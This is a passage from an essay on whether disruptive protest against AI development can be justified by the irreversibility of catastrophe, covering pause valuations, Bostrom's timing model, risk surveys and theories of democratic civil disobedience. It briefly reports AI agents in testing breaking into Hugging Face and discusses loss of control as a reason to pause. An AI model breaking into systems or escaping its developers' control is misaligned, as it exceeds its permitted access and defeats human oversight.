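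*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that irreversibility favours caution more widely than most economists had recognised, but not when people are very unwilling to trade benefits now for benefits later.

### A pause in numbers

Suppose a new AI technology would bring 1 unit of benefit in each of two periods, but has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous. If it is dangerous, it also does 15 units of harm, whether people start using it in the first period or the second.

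| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed now | 2 − (0.1 × 15) | 0.5 |
| Pause for one period, learn the truth, proceed only if safe | 0.9 × 1 | 0.9 |
| Pause, learn nothing, then proceed | 1 − (0.1 × 15) | −0.5 |
| Pause, learn nothing, then give up | 0 | 0 |

Proceeding now has a positive value, so by an ordinary calculation it is worth doing. A pause that reveals the truth is worth 0.4 more than proceeding now, even though it loses a whole period of benefits. If the pause reveals nothing, the sensible choice afterwards is not to proceed at all, so the pause is worth 0 and proceeding at once would have been better.

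A real pause would probably teach people only part of what they need to know. Suppose that researchers use it to develop a test that never rejects a safe system but misses some dangerous ones. With the numbers above, the pause is better than proceeding if the test catches more than five in seven dangerous systems (about 71 per cent), and worse if it catches fewer.

The figure of 0.9 already accounts for the benefits lost during the delay. Any further harm from delay, such as a clumsy law or a recession, reduces the remaining advantage of waiting. If that further harm equals 0.4, the two choices are equal, and if it is greater, proceeding is better.

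The pause is worth 0.4 units, so the value of a protest is 0.4 multiplied by the amount it raises the chance of a pause. If one unit is worth $100 billion and a blockade raises that chance by one in ten thousand, the blockade is worth $4 million, which might well exceed the cost of the police, the courts and everybody's lost time. But the protester should first subtract the chance that the blockade annoys lawmakers and makes a pause less likely. He should also ask what the same people could have achieved with a lawful march. If a march would have raised the chance nine tenths as much, breaking the law added only $400,000. Nobody knows these probabilities precisely, though researchers have measured some effects of disruptive protest on public opinion.

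The blockade may be unjustified even if its expected benefits exceed its expected harms. The commuters it delays did not agree to it, and the protester still owes some respect to their equal say, so a small expected gain does not outweigh what remains of the duty to wait.

### Would anyone learn anything?

Charlier shows in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* that the reason for delay can disappear when only an irreversible commitment produces new information. His example is the release of genetically modified organisms. One could say the same of AI, since nobody has studied a superintelligence and perhaps nobody can without building one. This is the Collingridge dilemma again, but here it counts against waiting.

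*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) argues that the value of a pause depends greatly on when it happens. Before AGI exists, safety researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which of their methods will carry over. Once it exists, they can study the system itself and use it in their research. Bostrom expects weeks or months of very rapid safety progress, then about a year of fairly fast progress, and then a slowdown as researchers run out of easy problems. His advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly towards AGI and then pausing briefly before deploying it widely.

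If Bostrom is right, protesters who want a pause now are asking for it at the wrong time. But his plan assumes that a developer can safely keep a finished system in the laboratory while people study it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were still in testing. Someone who fears loss of control therefore has reason to want the pause before developers build anything that could escape, even if researchers would learn less from it.

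During a pause in training larger models, researchers could study existing ones, and governments could hire inspectors and decide what would count as safe enough. A protester should be able to name what people would learn, who would learn it, and which results would let development continue; otherwise, he is asking for a pause that is worth nothing.

### The people who would die while waiting

Bostrom also gives the most forceful account of the harm delay would do. About 170,000 people die every day, or some 62 million a year, and he thinks superintelligence could cure nearly all the diseases that kill them and reverse ageing. He therefore compares building it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

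His simplest model supposes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that they would have about 1,400 if they had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for life. Let *x* be the chance that launching superintelligence kills everybody immediately. Launching it raises average life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97 per cent. If survivors would have only 60 years instead of 1,400, the limit is one in three.

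That model compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom then lets safety research reduce the risk each year and asks how long to wait. In the basic version, the best waiting time is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

where *p* is the risk today, *r* is the rate at which research reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after superintelligence. If the logarithm comes out negative, the best time is now. Suppose research cuts the risk by a tenth each year. A starting risk of 50 per cent then justifies waiting a little over nine years, 20 per cent justifies about eight months, and 10 per cent justifies no wait at all.

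So at a 10 per cent risk, launching is the better choice under Bostrom's formula, while pausing was better in the two-period example. The main reason is that the possible harm in the example was several times the possible benefit, whereas in Bostrom's model a person who dies loses 40 years and a person who lives gains more than 1,300. The example also assumed that one pause would resolve the uncertainty, while Bostrom's formula assumes only steady progress. When he adds safety tests to a later model, a short wait for the results is usually best.

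The stakes are so lopsided because he counts only people who are alive now and gives no weight to the later generations that extinction would prevent from existing. He points out that his earlier paper *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which did count future generations, found that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. Forecasts can't settle which approach to use, because the two differ about whose lives matter.

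Counting years of life also leaves out self-government. A population that lived for 1,400 years under machines it could not remove from power would score very well in this calculation, unless their quality of life was rated lower. Bostrom notes that the tolerable risk of a misaligned superintelligence may be higher than 97 per cent, since such a system might not kill everyone. But someone who fears a permanent loss of democratic choice would see people surviving without power as part of the problem.

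The objection is still serious, because a patient who dies a year before a cure arrives has suffered something irreversible, and a protester who helped to delay the cure shares some responsibility for it. The protester can reply that the survivors of a delay can decide to speed up, whereas nobody can change course after extinction. That is a good reason to treat the two losses differently, but 62 million deaths a year is not a minor loss, so a long pause requires much more justification than a short one.

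Another weakness of the surgery comparison is that a patient consents to an operation. Bostrom acknowledges that people's interests conflict. The old and the sick have most to gain from haste, while the young and healthy can more easily wait. Developers may be poor judges of this conflict. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that a risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, but that people who cared mainly about their own survival should accept an even higher risk. This conflict is a reason to leave the decision to everyone, and it counts against a company that decides alone as much as against a protester who wants to do the same.

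In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom treats Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any policy, but a critic in the LessWrong discussion of the paper expected people to quote it in favour of acceleration anyway.

### Handing the lead to a rival

Pausing may also achieve nothing if others continue. Bostrom warns that a moratorium could drive work underground or into less cooperative countries, and that an exemption for national security could move the work from companies to armies, with less public oversight.

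Suppose the example also includes a rival that might build the same technology while one country pauses, and that everyone suffers if the technology proves dangerous. Each percentage point of probability that the rival builds it lowers the value of the pause by 0.015, so pausing is better than proceeding only if that probability is below about 27 per cent. A country that is confident its rival will go ahead therefore gains nothing by stopping alone, even if it would learn a good deal during the pause.

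However, the calculation assumes that the technology is equally dangerous whoever builds it. If a hasty rival would be more dangerous than a careful leader, the case for a lone pause is weaker still, but a race may make the leader careless too. Who gets AI first matters a great deal if the danger is that somebody will use it to seize power. If the danger is instead that nobody can control it, winning the race is no protection, and both countries would be better off if neither built it.

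In that case the sensible aim is a pause that binds all the rivals. Bostrom thinks a brief one might be possible. If American and Chinese developers were equally advanced and about to build dangerous systems, their governments could agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that the biggest data centres were idle. But he also recognises that signatories might cheat, and that accusations of cheating could start a conflict.

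The same problem arises on a smaller scale between companies. A blockade that delays one developer for a week may only help its competitor. A protester who worries about giving rivals a lead should therefore demand a rule for every developer, or an agreement between governments, and use the blockade to draw attention to that demand. Such a demand also fits the argument from irreversibility better, because only lawmakers can grant it.

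### Precaution against what?

Many protesters prefer to appeal to the precautionary principle instead of doing these calculations. In one common version, the principle holds that people should not wait for full scientific certainty before they act against serious or irreversible damage. The 1992 Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement on the environment, contains a version of it, as does an ordinance in San Francisco, where Stop AI holds its protests.

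Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, objects that the principle can forbid the measures it requires. A country that burns less coal to protect the climate may build more nuclear power stations, which carry their own irreversible dangers. In a sense every loss is irreversible, because time runs in one direction. If a government delays an oil project for five years, people permanently lose the use of that oil during those years.

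Both points apply to AI. Continuing development might lead to extinction, and stopping it might leave people without help against a pandemic or another disaster. A pause might also lead to a foreclosing outcome. Bostrom fears that governments would need a strong system of control to enforce a long halt, and that this system could push the world towards totalitarianism. He also thinks a temporary pause could be repeatedly extended until it became permanent, without anyone deciding that it should.

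Sunstein still sees a use for precaution, but he thinks people have to compare the size and likelihood of the losses on each side. When he does this for climate change, he finds good reason to think that the irreversible damage justifies irreversible spending on lower emissions. The Rio and San Francisco texts also cover only *cost-effective* measures, so they already require some comparison. A protester can use precaution to answer someone who demands proof of catastrophe, but still has to weigh the losses a halt would cause.

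Option value also supports a pause with a sunset clause much better than the permanent ban that some opponents of AI want. As the OECD points out, waiting is better than deciding to preserve the forest for ever, as long as developing it might turn out to be the better choice. In the example, a permanent ban is worth 0 and an informative pause is worth 0.9. Someone may have other reasons for a permanent ban, such as a belief that no test could ever show superintelligence to be safe. But they can't defend the ban as a way of keeping the choice open unless later voters could easily repeal it.

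Sunstein distinguishes a second meaning of irreversibility, which the example leaves out. A loss can be irreversible because the thing lost was unique and no quantity of anything else could replace it. People mourn an extinct species partly for this reason, and not only because it had great value and they would have paid to keep the option of saving it. Self-government may be like this. If so, describing its loss with any number, including 15 units, is a mistake. But Sunstein adds that unique things are not infinitely valuable, and people who think a species is irreplaceable still decide how much farmland to give up for it.

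### What experts think the chance is

The 10 per cent in the example was invented, and experts disagree widely about the real figure. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median answer was a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. When the question mentioned people's inability to control AI, the median was 10 per cent. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, the median specialist gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent.

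Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are far outside this range. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they regard catastrophe as almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that such estimates are too unreliable to guide policy, because there are no past cases to count and no accepted theory to calculate from.

Both surveys are old by the standards of AI and came before the break-ins of 2026. They also asked different questions, and people who have spent their careers on AI risk are more likely than most to think it is serious. Nobody has a track record of predicting extinctions. The survey results are good evidence that many informed people take the danger seriously, but poor evidence of how large it is.

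The disagreement matters less than one might expect if a pause would reveal the truth. For each estimate, one can calculate how bad the harm must be for such a pause to be better than proceeding, assuming the pause has no further drawbacks.

| Chance that the technology is dangerous | Harm above which the pause is better, in periods of lost benefit |
|---|---|
| 0.38 per cent (median superforecaster, 2022) | 264 |
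| 3 per cent (median specialist, 2022) | 34 |
| 5 per cent (median researcher, 2023) | 21 |
| 10 per cent (the example) | 11 |

If a period is one year, pausing is the better choice even on the superforecasters' figure, provided that extinction would be worse than going without AI's benefits for 264 years. Most people would surely say it would. Bostrom might not, since he expects those benefits to include centuries of extra life. He and the protesters would then disagree mainly about the benefits of AI and the value of future generations, so a better estimate of the danger would not settle their disagreement. The table also assumes that people would learn something from a pause, and they would disagree about that too.

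### Small chances of enormous losses

One objection to this reasoning is that a large enough harm would justify a pause, however unlikely the harm is. In the table, a one-in-a-million chance is about enough when the harm is a million units. Someone could then justify stopping a project without any evidence, just by describing a terrible enough outcome that it might cause. Opponents of the Large Hadron Collider described such an outcome, and a court that followed this reasoning would have had to stop the accelerator.

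One can answer that any choice can be imagined to end in disaster. A particle accelerator might destroy the earth, but it might also lead to a discovery that one day saves it. Without real evidence for either possibility, there is no reason to act on one and ignore the other. Calculating the risks becomes useful only when there is evidence that one danger is more likely than the others. Physicists examined the danger from the accelerator and found that cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying anything.

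Defenders of AI protest can also say that they don't rely on tiny chances. A 5 per cent chance of dying would keep most people off an aeroplane. This reply is fair as long as they apply it consistently. If better evidence lowered the estimates to one in a million, they could not justify continuing to protest by saying that extinction would still be infinitely bad. They should be able to say how low the probability would have to be for them to stop.

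### Every cause can claim irreversibility

Someone who believes that a foetus has the same right to life as an adult sees every abortion as a killing that can't be undone, and expects many thousands more before the next election. If irreversible harm weakens the duty to wait, he seems to have at least as good a claim to be excused from it as an opponent of AI, whose claim depends on a forecast. Opponents of vaccines, immigration or genetically modified crops can make similar claims, and a principle that excused them all would leave very little of the duty.

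The distinction between irreversible and foreclosing outcomes answers part of this. Voters who permit abortion can forbid it later, and in several countries they have changed the law more than once. Opponents of abortion can rightly reply that this does not help the dead, and the gravity of the wrong may be a reason for civil disobedience on other grounds. But they are not complaining that citizens are losing their ability to correct the decision. The two sides also disagree mainly about the moral status of a foetus, which no experiment can settle.

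The rest of the answer has to come from evidence. A protester's sincerity can't be enough, because people on all sides are sincere. Nor can the protester simply cite his own expertise, since citizens who lack it have an equal say and he is asking them to excuse his disobedience. Before a claim of irreversible harm bears on the duty to wait, it should meet conditions that people outside the movement can check:

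1. The feared outcome would take away people's later ability to decide, and the protester can explain why they could not recover it.
2. He can describe how the outcome would come about, step by step, so that others can look for the weakest step.
3. The evidence is public, and a substantial number of qualified people who do not belong to the movement think the danger is real and not merely conceivable.
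4. He says beforehand what findings would lead him to lower his estimate or give up the protest.
5. He counts the dangers of stopping by the same standard as the dangers of going on.

The protester still has to judge his own claim first and, as Singer says, he may be wrong. But if he publishes his reasons in this form, other people can judge him by those reasons, which are a better basis than his confidence.

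The conditions also apply to someone who would break the law to speed AI up. If he cites only the patients who will die without a cure, he fails the first condition, because the survivors can still end the delay. He could instead argue that an engineered pandemic will end civilisation unless superintelligence arrives in time to prevent it. That would be a foreclosing outcome, but he would still need to show how likely it is, why only superintelligence could prevent it, and why superintelligence would not be more dangerous than the disease.

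Opponents of AI meet some of the conditions better than others. Extinction and lasting loss of political control satisfy the first. The surveys support the third well, since most of the researchers who answered work on AI and have no obvious interest in stopping it. The second is harder to meet because, although several routes to catastrophe are public and detailed, each has at least one step that rests on argument alone, such as the step from breaking into a company to taking over a country. Stop AI's proposal does poorly on the fifth condition because it treats a mistaken halt as doing little harm, which leaves out the patients. Few activists of any kind say what would change their minds.

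A protester who says that AI carries a serious but uncertain risk of foreclosing future democratic choice, and who asks for a pause with a stated purpose and an end date, can meet all five criteria. A protester fails at least two by claiming that AI will certainly kill everyone within three years and that stopping it would have no downside.

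## Which forms of disobedience return a decision to the public?

People with good evidence that AI could take away future choices may still protest in a way that takes the decision away from everyone else. If they object to a few companies deciding for all of humanity, they can hardly fix the problem by doing the same. Political theorists have tried to work out when lawbreaking returns a decision to the public, and they disagree about how much pressure protesters may apply.

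### Markovits on decisions the public never made

Rawls and many later defenders of civil disobedience justify it by appealing to rights, on the ground that a majority has treated some people in a way that no majority may. Markovits (2005), in *Democratic Disobedience*, argues that this argument can't justify breaking the law over the Vietnam War or nuclear missiles, because a democratic government is probably entitled to fight a war or station missiles, even foolishly. He thinks disobedience can be justified in these cases because the public never properly decided to do either.

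Markovits, a law professor at Yale, begins by asking why outvoted citizens should regard a law as partly their own. He answers that they took part in the arguments, party contests and elections that produced it. These practices work only if settled questions stay settled for a while, so every democracy has procedures and habits that make such questions hard to reopen. He compares this with a person's intentions. For example, someone who reconsidered every morning whether to train for a marathon would never run one, but someone who never reconsidered might run it on a broken ankle. Democracies, like stubborn people, occasionally need a shock to make them reconsider.

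Sometimes this inertia protects a policy that citizens never considered, or considered so long ago that it is no longer theirs. Markovits calls this a democratic deficit. In the typical case, an option has substantial support, but no major party adopts it, the mainstream press ignores it and lawful protest makes no difference. Losing a vote doesn't amount to a deficit, and neither does a poll in which most people want something else. When there is a deficit, disobedience can do what some judges do when they send an outdated statute back to the legislature, which remains free to pass it again.

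Markovits's best example is the British Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament. In the early 1960s its leaders rejected disobedience as undemocratic because they knew they were in a minority. Markovits thinks they were mistaken, since the public had never really debated the bomb. In the 1980s the campaign broke the law over the same NATO missiles that West Germans were protesting. The Labour Party fought the 1983 election on unilateral disarmament and lost badly, and the missiles came anyway. Markovits still counts the campaign's disobedience as a success because the government now had to defend its policy in public. This is a modest standard of success, and most people who sat down outside the bases presumably wanted the missiles gone.

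Under the theory, protesters may use coercion to make the public reconsider a policy, but not to determine what it concludes. Their justification ends once the public has taken up the question, even if the public reaffirms the policy. Markovits cites the British miners' strike of 1984–85 as a warning. The union's leader, Arthur Scargill, tried to use direct action to defeat a government that had just won an election, and he refused to hold a ballot even among his own members.

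This partly answers Dworkin's charge of civil blackmail, because protesters who cause disruption could be trying to force a debate whose result they would accept. The people at a particular blockade might not accept it.

Markovits's theory fits AI protest better than Rawls's. Nobody voted to build superintelligence. Companies drifted towards it through commercial research, and Markovits mentions slow, unnoticed change as one way a policy can escape public approval. He also thinks the case for disobedience is stronger where laws are hard to change, as in the United States. But it is becoming harder to claim a democratic deficit, because by the autumn of 2026 politicians in several American states, Washington and Beijing had taken up AI. A protester would have to show that politicians are discussing how to manage superintelligence and not whether anyone should build it, which may well be true.

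A protester may also find it hard to tell a democratic deficit from a disagreement. Muller raises this objection to the theory in *Liberal, Republican and Deliberative Democratic Civil Disobedience*, arguing that it is unclear when citizens merely dislike a collective decision and when they have moved so far from it that it is no longer theirs. People on the losing side are naturally inclined to believe that the decision is no longer theirs.

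### Smith on issues that public debate ignores

Smith's *Civil Disobedience and Deliberative Democracy* (2013) follows Habermas in starting from the quality of public debate, and devotes a chapter to "deliberative inertia", the failure of public discussion to take up an issue that deserves attention. Muller summarises Smith's conditions. The issue must be urgent, which protesters can show by pointing to irreversible consequences. Something must be seriously obstructing debate, as when rich countries' pollution harms people abroad who have no say. Protesters must not promote laws that exclude others from public life, and they may coerce others only to publicise their arguments and revive the discussion.

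Irreversibility can make an issue urgent enough for protesters to push it onto the agenda, but it gives them no right to dictate the answer. The condition about obstruction fits AI in one respect, because a catastrophe caused by a company in California would kill people in Kenya and Peru who never had a vote on American law.

Smith (2020), in *Deliberation in an Age of (Un)Civil Resistance*, pays more attention than in his earlier work to how protesters impose burdens on others. He criticises some theorists for judging coercive protest only by whether it improves public debate. He argues, citing Mathew Humphrey and Marc Stears (2006), that the burdens a sit-down protest imposes on an organisation differ in kind from those that harassment and intimidation impose on its employees. A campaign of intimidation might start an excellent debate and still be wrong. He also wants the burdens to fall,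 as far as possible, on the people responsible, partly because bystanders who suffer tend to resent the cause. On this view, protesters may block the entrance to an AI company's office but should not follow its researchers home.

### García Gibson's challenge

García Gibson (2021), in *Undemocratic Climate Protests*, thinks theories of this kind make coercive protest sound more democratic than it is. Such protest does not always improve deliberation, and it gives some people a means of controlling official decisions that others affected by those decisions lack. He still thinks coercive protest can be right where it is necessary to limit climate change, which threatens the basic rights of so many people that those rights outweigh the right to democracy.

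García Gibson's companion article in Spanish, *Cambio climático y desobediencia coercitiva* (2022), begins with a principle of non-interference, under which people have a moral duty not to influence a democratic process illegally. The principle forbids coercion but nearly always allows persuasion, because people persuaded by reasons still make up their own minds. By coercion he means force, deception or making refusal more burdensome, and he focuses on the last. If one group can make refusal more burdensome by blocking roads, while its opponents cannot or reasonably believe they shouldn't, the two sides no longer have an equal say.

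He then turns to Extinction Rebellion, a climate group that had carried out at least ten disruptive actions in London alone. The group said it disrupted the city to get its message across, but he argues that after ten such actions people knew the message. Perhaps the group wanted them to discuss it. A group can bring that about by giving people reasons to discuss a subject or by making life unpleasant until they do, but only the first is persuasion. This is a fair criticism of the view that forcing a debate leaves everyone's equal say untouched, since a group that controls what a country talks about already has unusual power.

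García Gibson considers three ways of rescuing the claim that coercive protest serves democracy:

- Protesters may be making up for the influence of the oil industry. He accepts that this can be part of a justification, but notes that most climate activists come from the middle and upper classes, and suspects that many voters simply disagree with them or do not care.
- Protesters may be opening a debate that others have closed. Yet most European parliaments contain green parties, and the United States Congress has debated climate change since at least 2007.
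- Protesters may be protecting the conditions of democracy, because people who have died or lost everything cannot take part in later decisions. He finds this plausible but thinks it insulting as the *main* reason, rather as it would insult slaves to say that slavery should end because it is undemocratic.

The third rescue is close to the argument from irreversibility, so the insult would apply to that argument too. It would be odd to tell people that the worst thing about their extinction is that they couldn't vote in the next election. But a protester can have one reason for opposing AI and another for not waiting. He opposes it because people may die, and when critics tell him to wait for the next election, he answers that there may not be one. He can give that answer even if losing the vote is not what he minds most.

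García Gibson argues that some coercive protest is undemocratic but may still be justified. The duty not to interfere lapses when a democracy's decisions violate basic rights, and he thinks this holds even if the violation is an honest mistake. This goes further than Christiano, who had in mind an assembly that knowingly violates rights. Protesters must still weigh what they do to democracy against what they prevent. Four considerations favour the climate protesters: the number of people at risk, the greater importance of food, water and shelter, the limited and temporary nature of the interference, and irreversibility. The last consideration applies the argument from self-correction to the climate, and he traces it to Mathew Humphrey's *Ecological Politics and Democratic Theory* (2007). Governments can compensate people for unfair taxes and restore their rights, but nobody can bring back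 those who starved, and a stable climate, once lost, would not return for at least a thousand years.

The argument is harder to make about AI. García Gibson relies on the fact that nearly all scientists agree that emissions are warming the planet and will probably kill or displace millions, so voters who reject climate policy are often denying established facts. A voter who doubts that AI will cause extinction, however, may agree with many AI researchers. His ranking of rights also supports only those opponents of AI who fear mass death. It does not help those who fear that people will live comfortably but lose political power, because those people would still have food, water and shelter.

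Tretter and Centeno (2025), in *Fight for your (climate) rights!*, argue that we need not choose between protecting the climate and protecting democracy, because each depends on the other. They defend Last Generation, a climate protest group, as fighting for both. The argument is attractive in general and also applies to AI, since an AI catastrophe could end democracy. But it does not establish whether a particular group may hold up traffic after voters have heard its case and rejected it.

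### What irreversibility can justify

The irreversibility argument against AI development is that it might leave the public unable to decide. Protest that relies on this argument should therefore leave the public able to decide, including in favour of the companies. The argument can justify pressure to hold a debate, take a vote or delay a dangerous step until after the vote, but it cannot justify forcing an outcome, even the right one. Protesters who want to force an outcome need a different justification, such as García Gibson's appeal to basic rights, and much stronger evidence, because they are asking the public to give up its say rather than use it.

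Protesters who physically stopped a company from training a dangerous model would preserve everyone's chance to choose, which may be a reason to use force, but they would also make the future of AI depend on their permission. Courts do something comparable when they issue an injunction, an order that keeps things as they are until a trial. The judge who grants it has no stake in the case, hears the other side and can lift it. Protesters would be judging their own case and, unless they set an end date, also deciding how long the delay lasts.

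The argument goes beyond Markovits in one way. On his theory, if a legislature seriously debated superintelligence and voted to allow it, that would remove the democratic deficit and with it the justification for breaking the law. But an outcome that foreclosed future democratic choice would be no easier to undo after the vote, so the losers would still have less reason to wait than the losers of an ordinary vote. They could fairly protest again if new evidence appeared, or if the danger came close before the next election. However, they would be asking people who had just listened to them to listen again, and each new protest would look more like an attempt to wear the majority down.

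### From a sit-in to sabotage

A rough test is whether the public could hear the protesters out, reject their demands, and still get what it chose. The harder a protest makes this, the more the protesters are deciding for the public instead of returning the decision to it.

| Action | Effect on the company | Can the public still say no? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic sit-in | Almost none | Yes, by doing nothing | Reopens the decision |
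| Brief blockade | Some hours of work lost | Yes, at a small cost | Reopens it, if the blockade is open and then ends |
| Sustained blockade | Weeks lost, perhaps a project abandoned | Only if the police clear it or the company holds out | Tends to replace it |
| Sabotage | Equipment or data destroyed | Not until the company has rebuilt what it lost | Replaces it |

The ranking depends on more than duration, since ten brief blockades in a row amount to a sustained one, and a long occupation of a lawn outside an office may obstruct nobody. It also depends on what would make the protesters leave. Protesters who will end a blockade when a legislature holds a hearing are trying to get the subject discussed, whereas those who will end it only when the company shuts down are trying to force the outcome they want. Markovits quotes a study of the peace movement that distinguished being visible from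 being effective at blocking a policy. An awkward implication is that protesters who are good at blocking things are harder to defend.

Stop AI says its protests are meant to make the public aware of the danger, which would reopen the decision. But in the same proposal, it says a small group could "very easily" stop AGI by repeatedly barricading offices and data centres, in which case that group would have made the decision for everyone.

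Sabotage has defenders, and Smith reports that some philosophers regard attacks on police cars or monuments as messages. Paint on a company's sign might well be a message too. Destroying the machines that train a model is different, because most of the effect comes from losing the machines and would be the same if nobody learned why they were destroyed. Saboteurs also usually hide, so they don't explain themselves or accept punishment, and the public can't argue with them.

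An illegal leak may do more for public choice than any blockade. Markovits thinks that Daniel Ellsberg's release of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, could have been justified as democratic disobedience, because secrecy was one of the main obstacles to a proper debate. An employee who published a company's hidden safety tests would likewise give voters information they needed to decide. But publishing the weights of a dangerous model would take a decision away from the public, since nobody could recall them.

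### What protesters may ask for

Markovits suspects that democratic disobedience works better without a programme of its own, since its purpose is to widen the debate. Muller disagrees, arguing that a clear alternative attracts more attention and gives people something to debate. Muller seems right about AI, because a protester who asks only for "a conversation" may get no more than a panel discussion. Protesters can say which policy they favour and still leave the decision to the public, provided they don't keep up a blockade until the public agrees with them. In *Can Climate Civil Disobedience be Justified?*, Bamford (2023) observes that climate protesters rarely insist on one exact set of policies and mostly want some set that treats the problem as urgent.

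A demand for a short pause followed by a public decision fits the argument best, because it returns the question to the public. Protesters should specify who will decide and when. Without a required decision, the side that prefers the pause can prolong it.

A citizens' assembly is a body of ordinary people, usually chosen by lot, who hear evidence and recommend a policy. Extinction Rebellion demanded one in 2019, and García Gibson cites this as a case of coercive protesters trying to promote democracy rather than impose their own solution. An assembly on AI would suit protesters who think companies have captured the legislature. A few hundred people chosen by lot should not be able to bind a country, but they can advise the legislature or draft a question for a referendum. Protesters who demand an assembly should also be ready for it to recommend that AI development continue.

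A treaty would bind several countries and be harder to undo than a statute, but treaties often allow withdrawal. The one that removed the missiles from Germany let either side withdraw on six months' notice, and the United States did so in 2019. A treaty can also restrain rival countries, which a national pause cannot. Bamford answers the similar worry about emissions by comparing polluting countries to a firing squad, in which a member who refuses to shoot has done right even if the others kill the prisoner. That may be a good reason for a country to hold back, but its voters will still lose their say if another country builds an AI system that nobody can control.

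### Would a permanent ban bind the future?

Stop AI goes much further, asking governments to shut down all work on general-purpose AI, destroy the existing models and ban new ones permanently. The threshold is the ability of GPT-4, a model from 2023, so the ban would cover most of the chatbots people now use. Governments would also disband the companies concerned, track computer hardware as they track supplies for nuclear weapons, and outlaw all text, pictures, sound and video made by AI. They would limit the training of any neural network to a total of 10¹² calculations, which an ordinary laptop can do in seconds. Stop AI compares this limit with the power of IBM's Watson, the computer that won a television quiz in 2011, but its figure for Watson is a speed, which can't be compared with a total number of calculations.

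The irreversibility argument can't support several of these demands. Fake pictures of politicians are a real problem, but voters can still ban them later. A group that blocks a road for the whole list can cite irreversibility only for the part about superintelligence.

A legislature could repeal a permanent ban on superintelligence by the same procedure that passed it, because "permanent" in an ordinary statute means only that it has no end date. Critics can object that even such a ban takes away later choice, since people in 2060 might have good reasons to want superintelligence and find that their grandparents had forbidden it. That objection fails if it treats the ban as equivalent to extinction, which nobody can reverse.

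The reply is less convincing about how easy repeal would be. Congress took 38 years to correct the Delaney Clause on food additives. Once a ban was in force, the inertia that Markovits describes would protect it, and those who wanted to lift it would be the outsiders struggling for attention. A constitutional amendment would be even harder to undo.

Stop AI's proposals would also make it harder for the public to change its mind. Destroying the models and dispersing the teams that built them would make a reversal slow and expensive, though people could rebuild both. The proposed federal agency is a worse obstacle, because its members would have to *believe* that controlling superintelligence is impossible. An agency meant to advise the public on a danger should be able to find out that the danger has passed, but if researchers found a way to control superintelligence, this one would have to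 exclude anyone convinced by their evidence.

Lawmakers could fix most of this without giving up the ban by voting on it again every few years, on the advice of an agency open to people of different opinions. Stop AI argues that no experiment could prove that such a system will stay safe forever, so it might see nothing to review. But if it is right, the reviews will keep reaching the same conclusion and the ban will stay in place.

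A sit-in for a permanent ban is still an appeal, even if the demand is unwise, because the public can reject the ban or pass a milder version. What protesters demand matters much more when they refuse to move until they get it.

### Breaking the law of trespass to oppose a company

Protesters who trespass at an AI company's offices usually break a law they do not oppose, which philosophers call indirect disobedience. Direct disobedience breaks the law that the protester opposes, as when Gandhi and his followers collected salt in defiance of the British salt laws.

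Indirect disobedience is often the only option, though it can look like an evasion. Bamford points out that Thoreau had no way to disobey slavery or the war with Mexico, so he refused to pay a tax. An opponent of AI is in the same position. Rawls gives the example of a harsh law against treason, which nobody should oppose by committing treason. In *Expert Report*, written for the trial of two climate activists in British Columbia, Brownlee (2023) concludes that restrained indirect protest, as a last resort, can have as good a claim to justification as Rosa Parks's refusal to give up her bus seat.

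This does not justify breaking every law. Markovits distinguishes the law that protesters disobey from the law or policy that they defy. Someone who trespasses to oppose a war disobeys the law of trespass but defies only the war. Someone who robs a stranger to pay for a protest also defies the law against robbery, even if he says he is opposing something else. Protesters can avoid defying the law they disobey by choosing a place connected with their complaint, staying briefly, damaging nothing and accepting arrest. The entrance to a laboratory trying to build superintelligence is therefore a better place than a busy bridge unconnected with AI. It is also fairer by Smith's standard, because most of the burden falls on the company. But it may be less effective at reopening a debate. Bamford says that climate activists turned to disrupting the public because hardly anyone noticed when they blocked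 pipelines.

Protesters can put as much pressure as they like on OpenAI without taking a decision away from voters, but only as long as voters and their representatives have not considered the matter. García Gibson's principle of non-interference protects only democratic processes that make enforceable rules, and a board of directors is not one. Once a legislature has debated a halt and declined to order one, however, it has decided that companies may continue, and protesters who make it impossible for them to continue are overruling the legislature.

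If a blockade forced a company to pause, the decision would still not return to the public, because voters would have no more say in that pause than they had in OpenAI's own pauses. A protest at a company's offices therefore needs to include a demand to lawmakers.

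## Does disruptive protest change what the public and lawmakers discuss?

The fourth premise of the argument from irreversibility is that civil disobedience can help keep the choice about AI open. This depends on whether it influences the public and lawmakers, which social scientists have studied for other causes, mainly civil rights and the climate.

A protest can get into the news, make people think an issue is important, win support for a policy, or lead lawmakers to act. The first two effects are agenda-setting, which means getting the public and lawmakers to focus on an issue rather than persuading them of an answer. A protest can have any one of these effects without the others, so two people can disagree about whether the same blockade worked.

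### From the street to Congress in the 1960s

In a 2020 study, the American political scientist Omar Wasow examined these effects for Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. He used nearly 275,000 front-page headlines from seven newspapers, some 400,000 pages of congressional debate, and polls that asked people to name the country's most important problem. The share naming civil rights rose from about 5 per cent in December 1962 to 48 per cent by the middle of 1963, a year of large protests, and then fell almost as fast.

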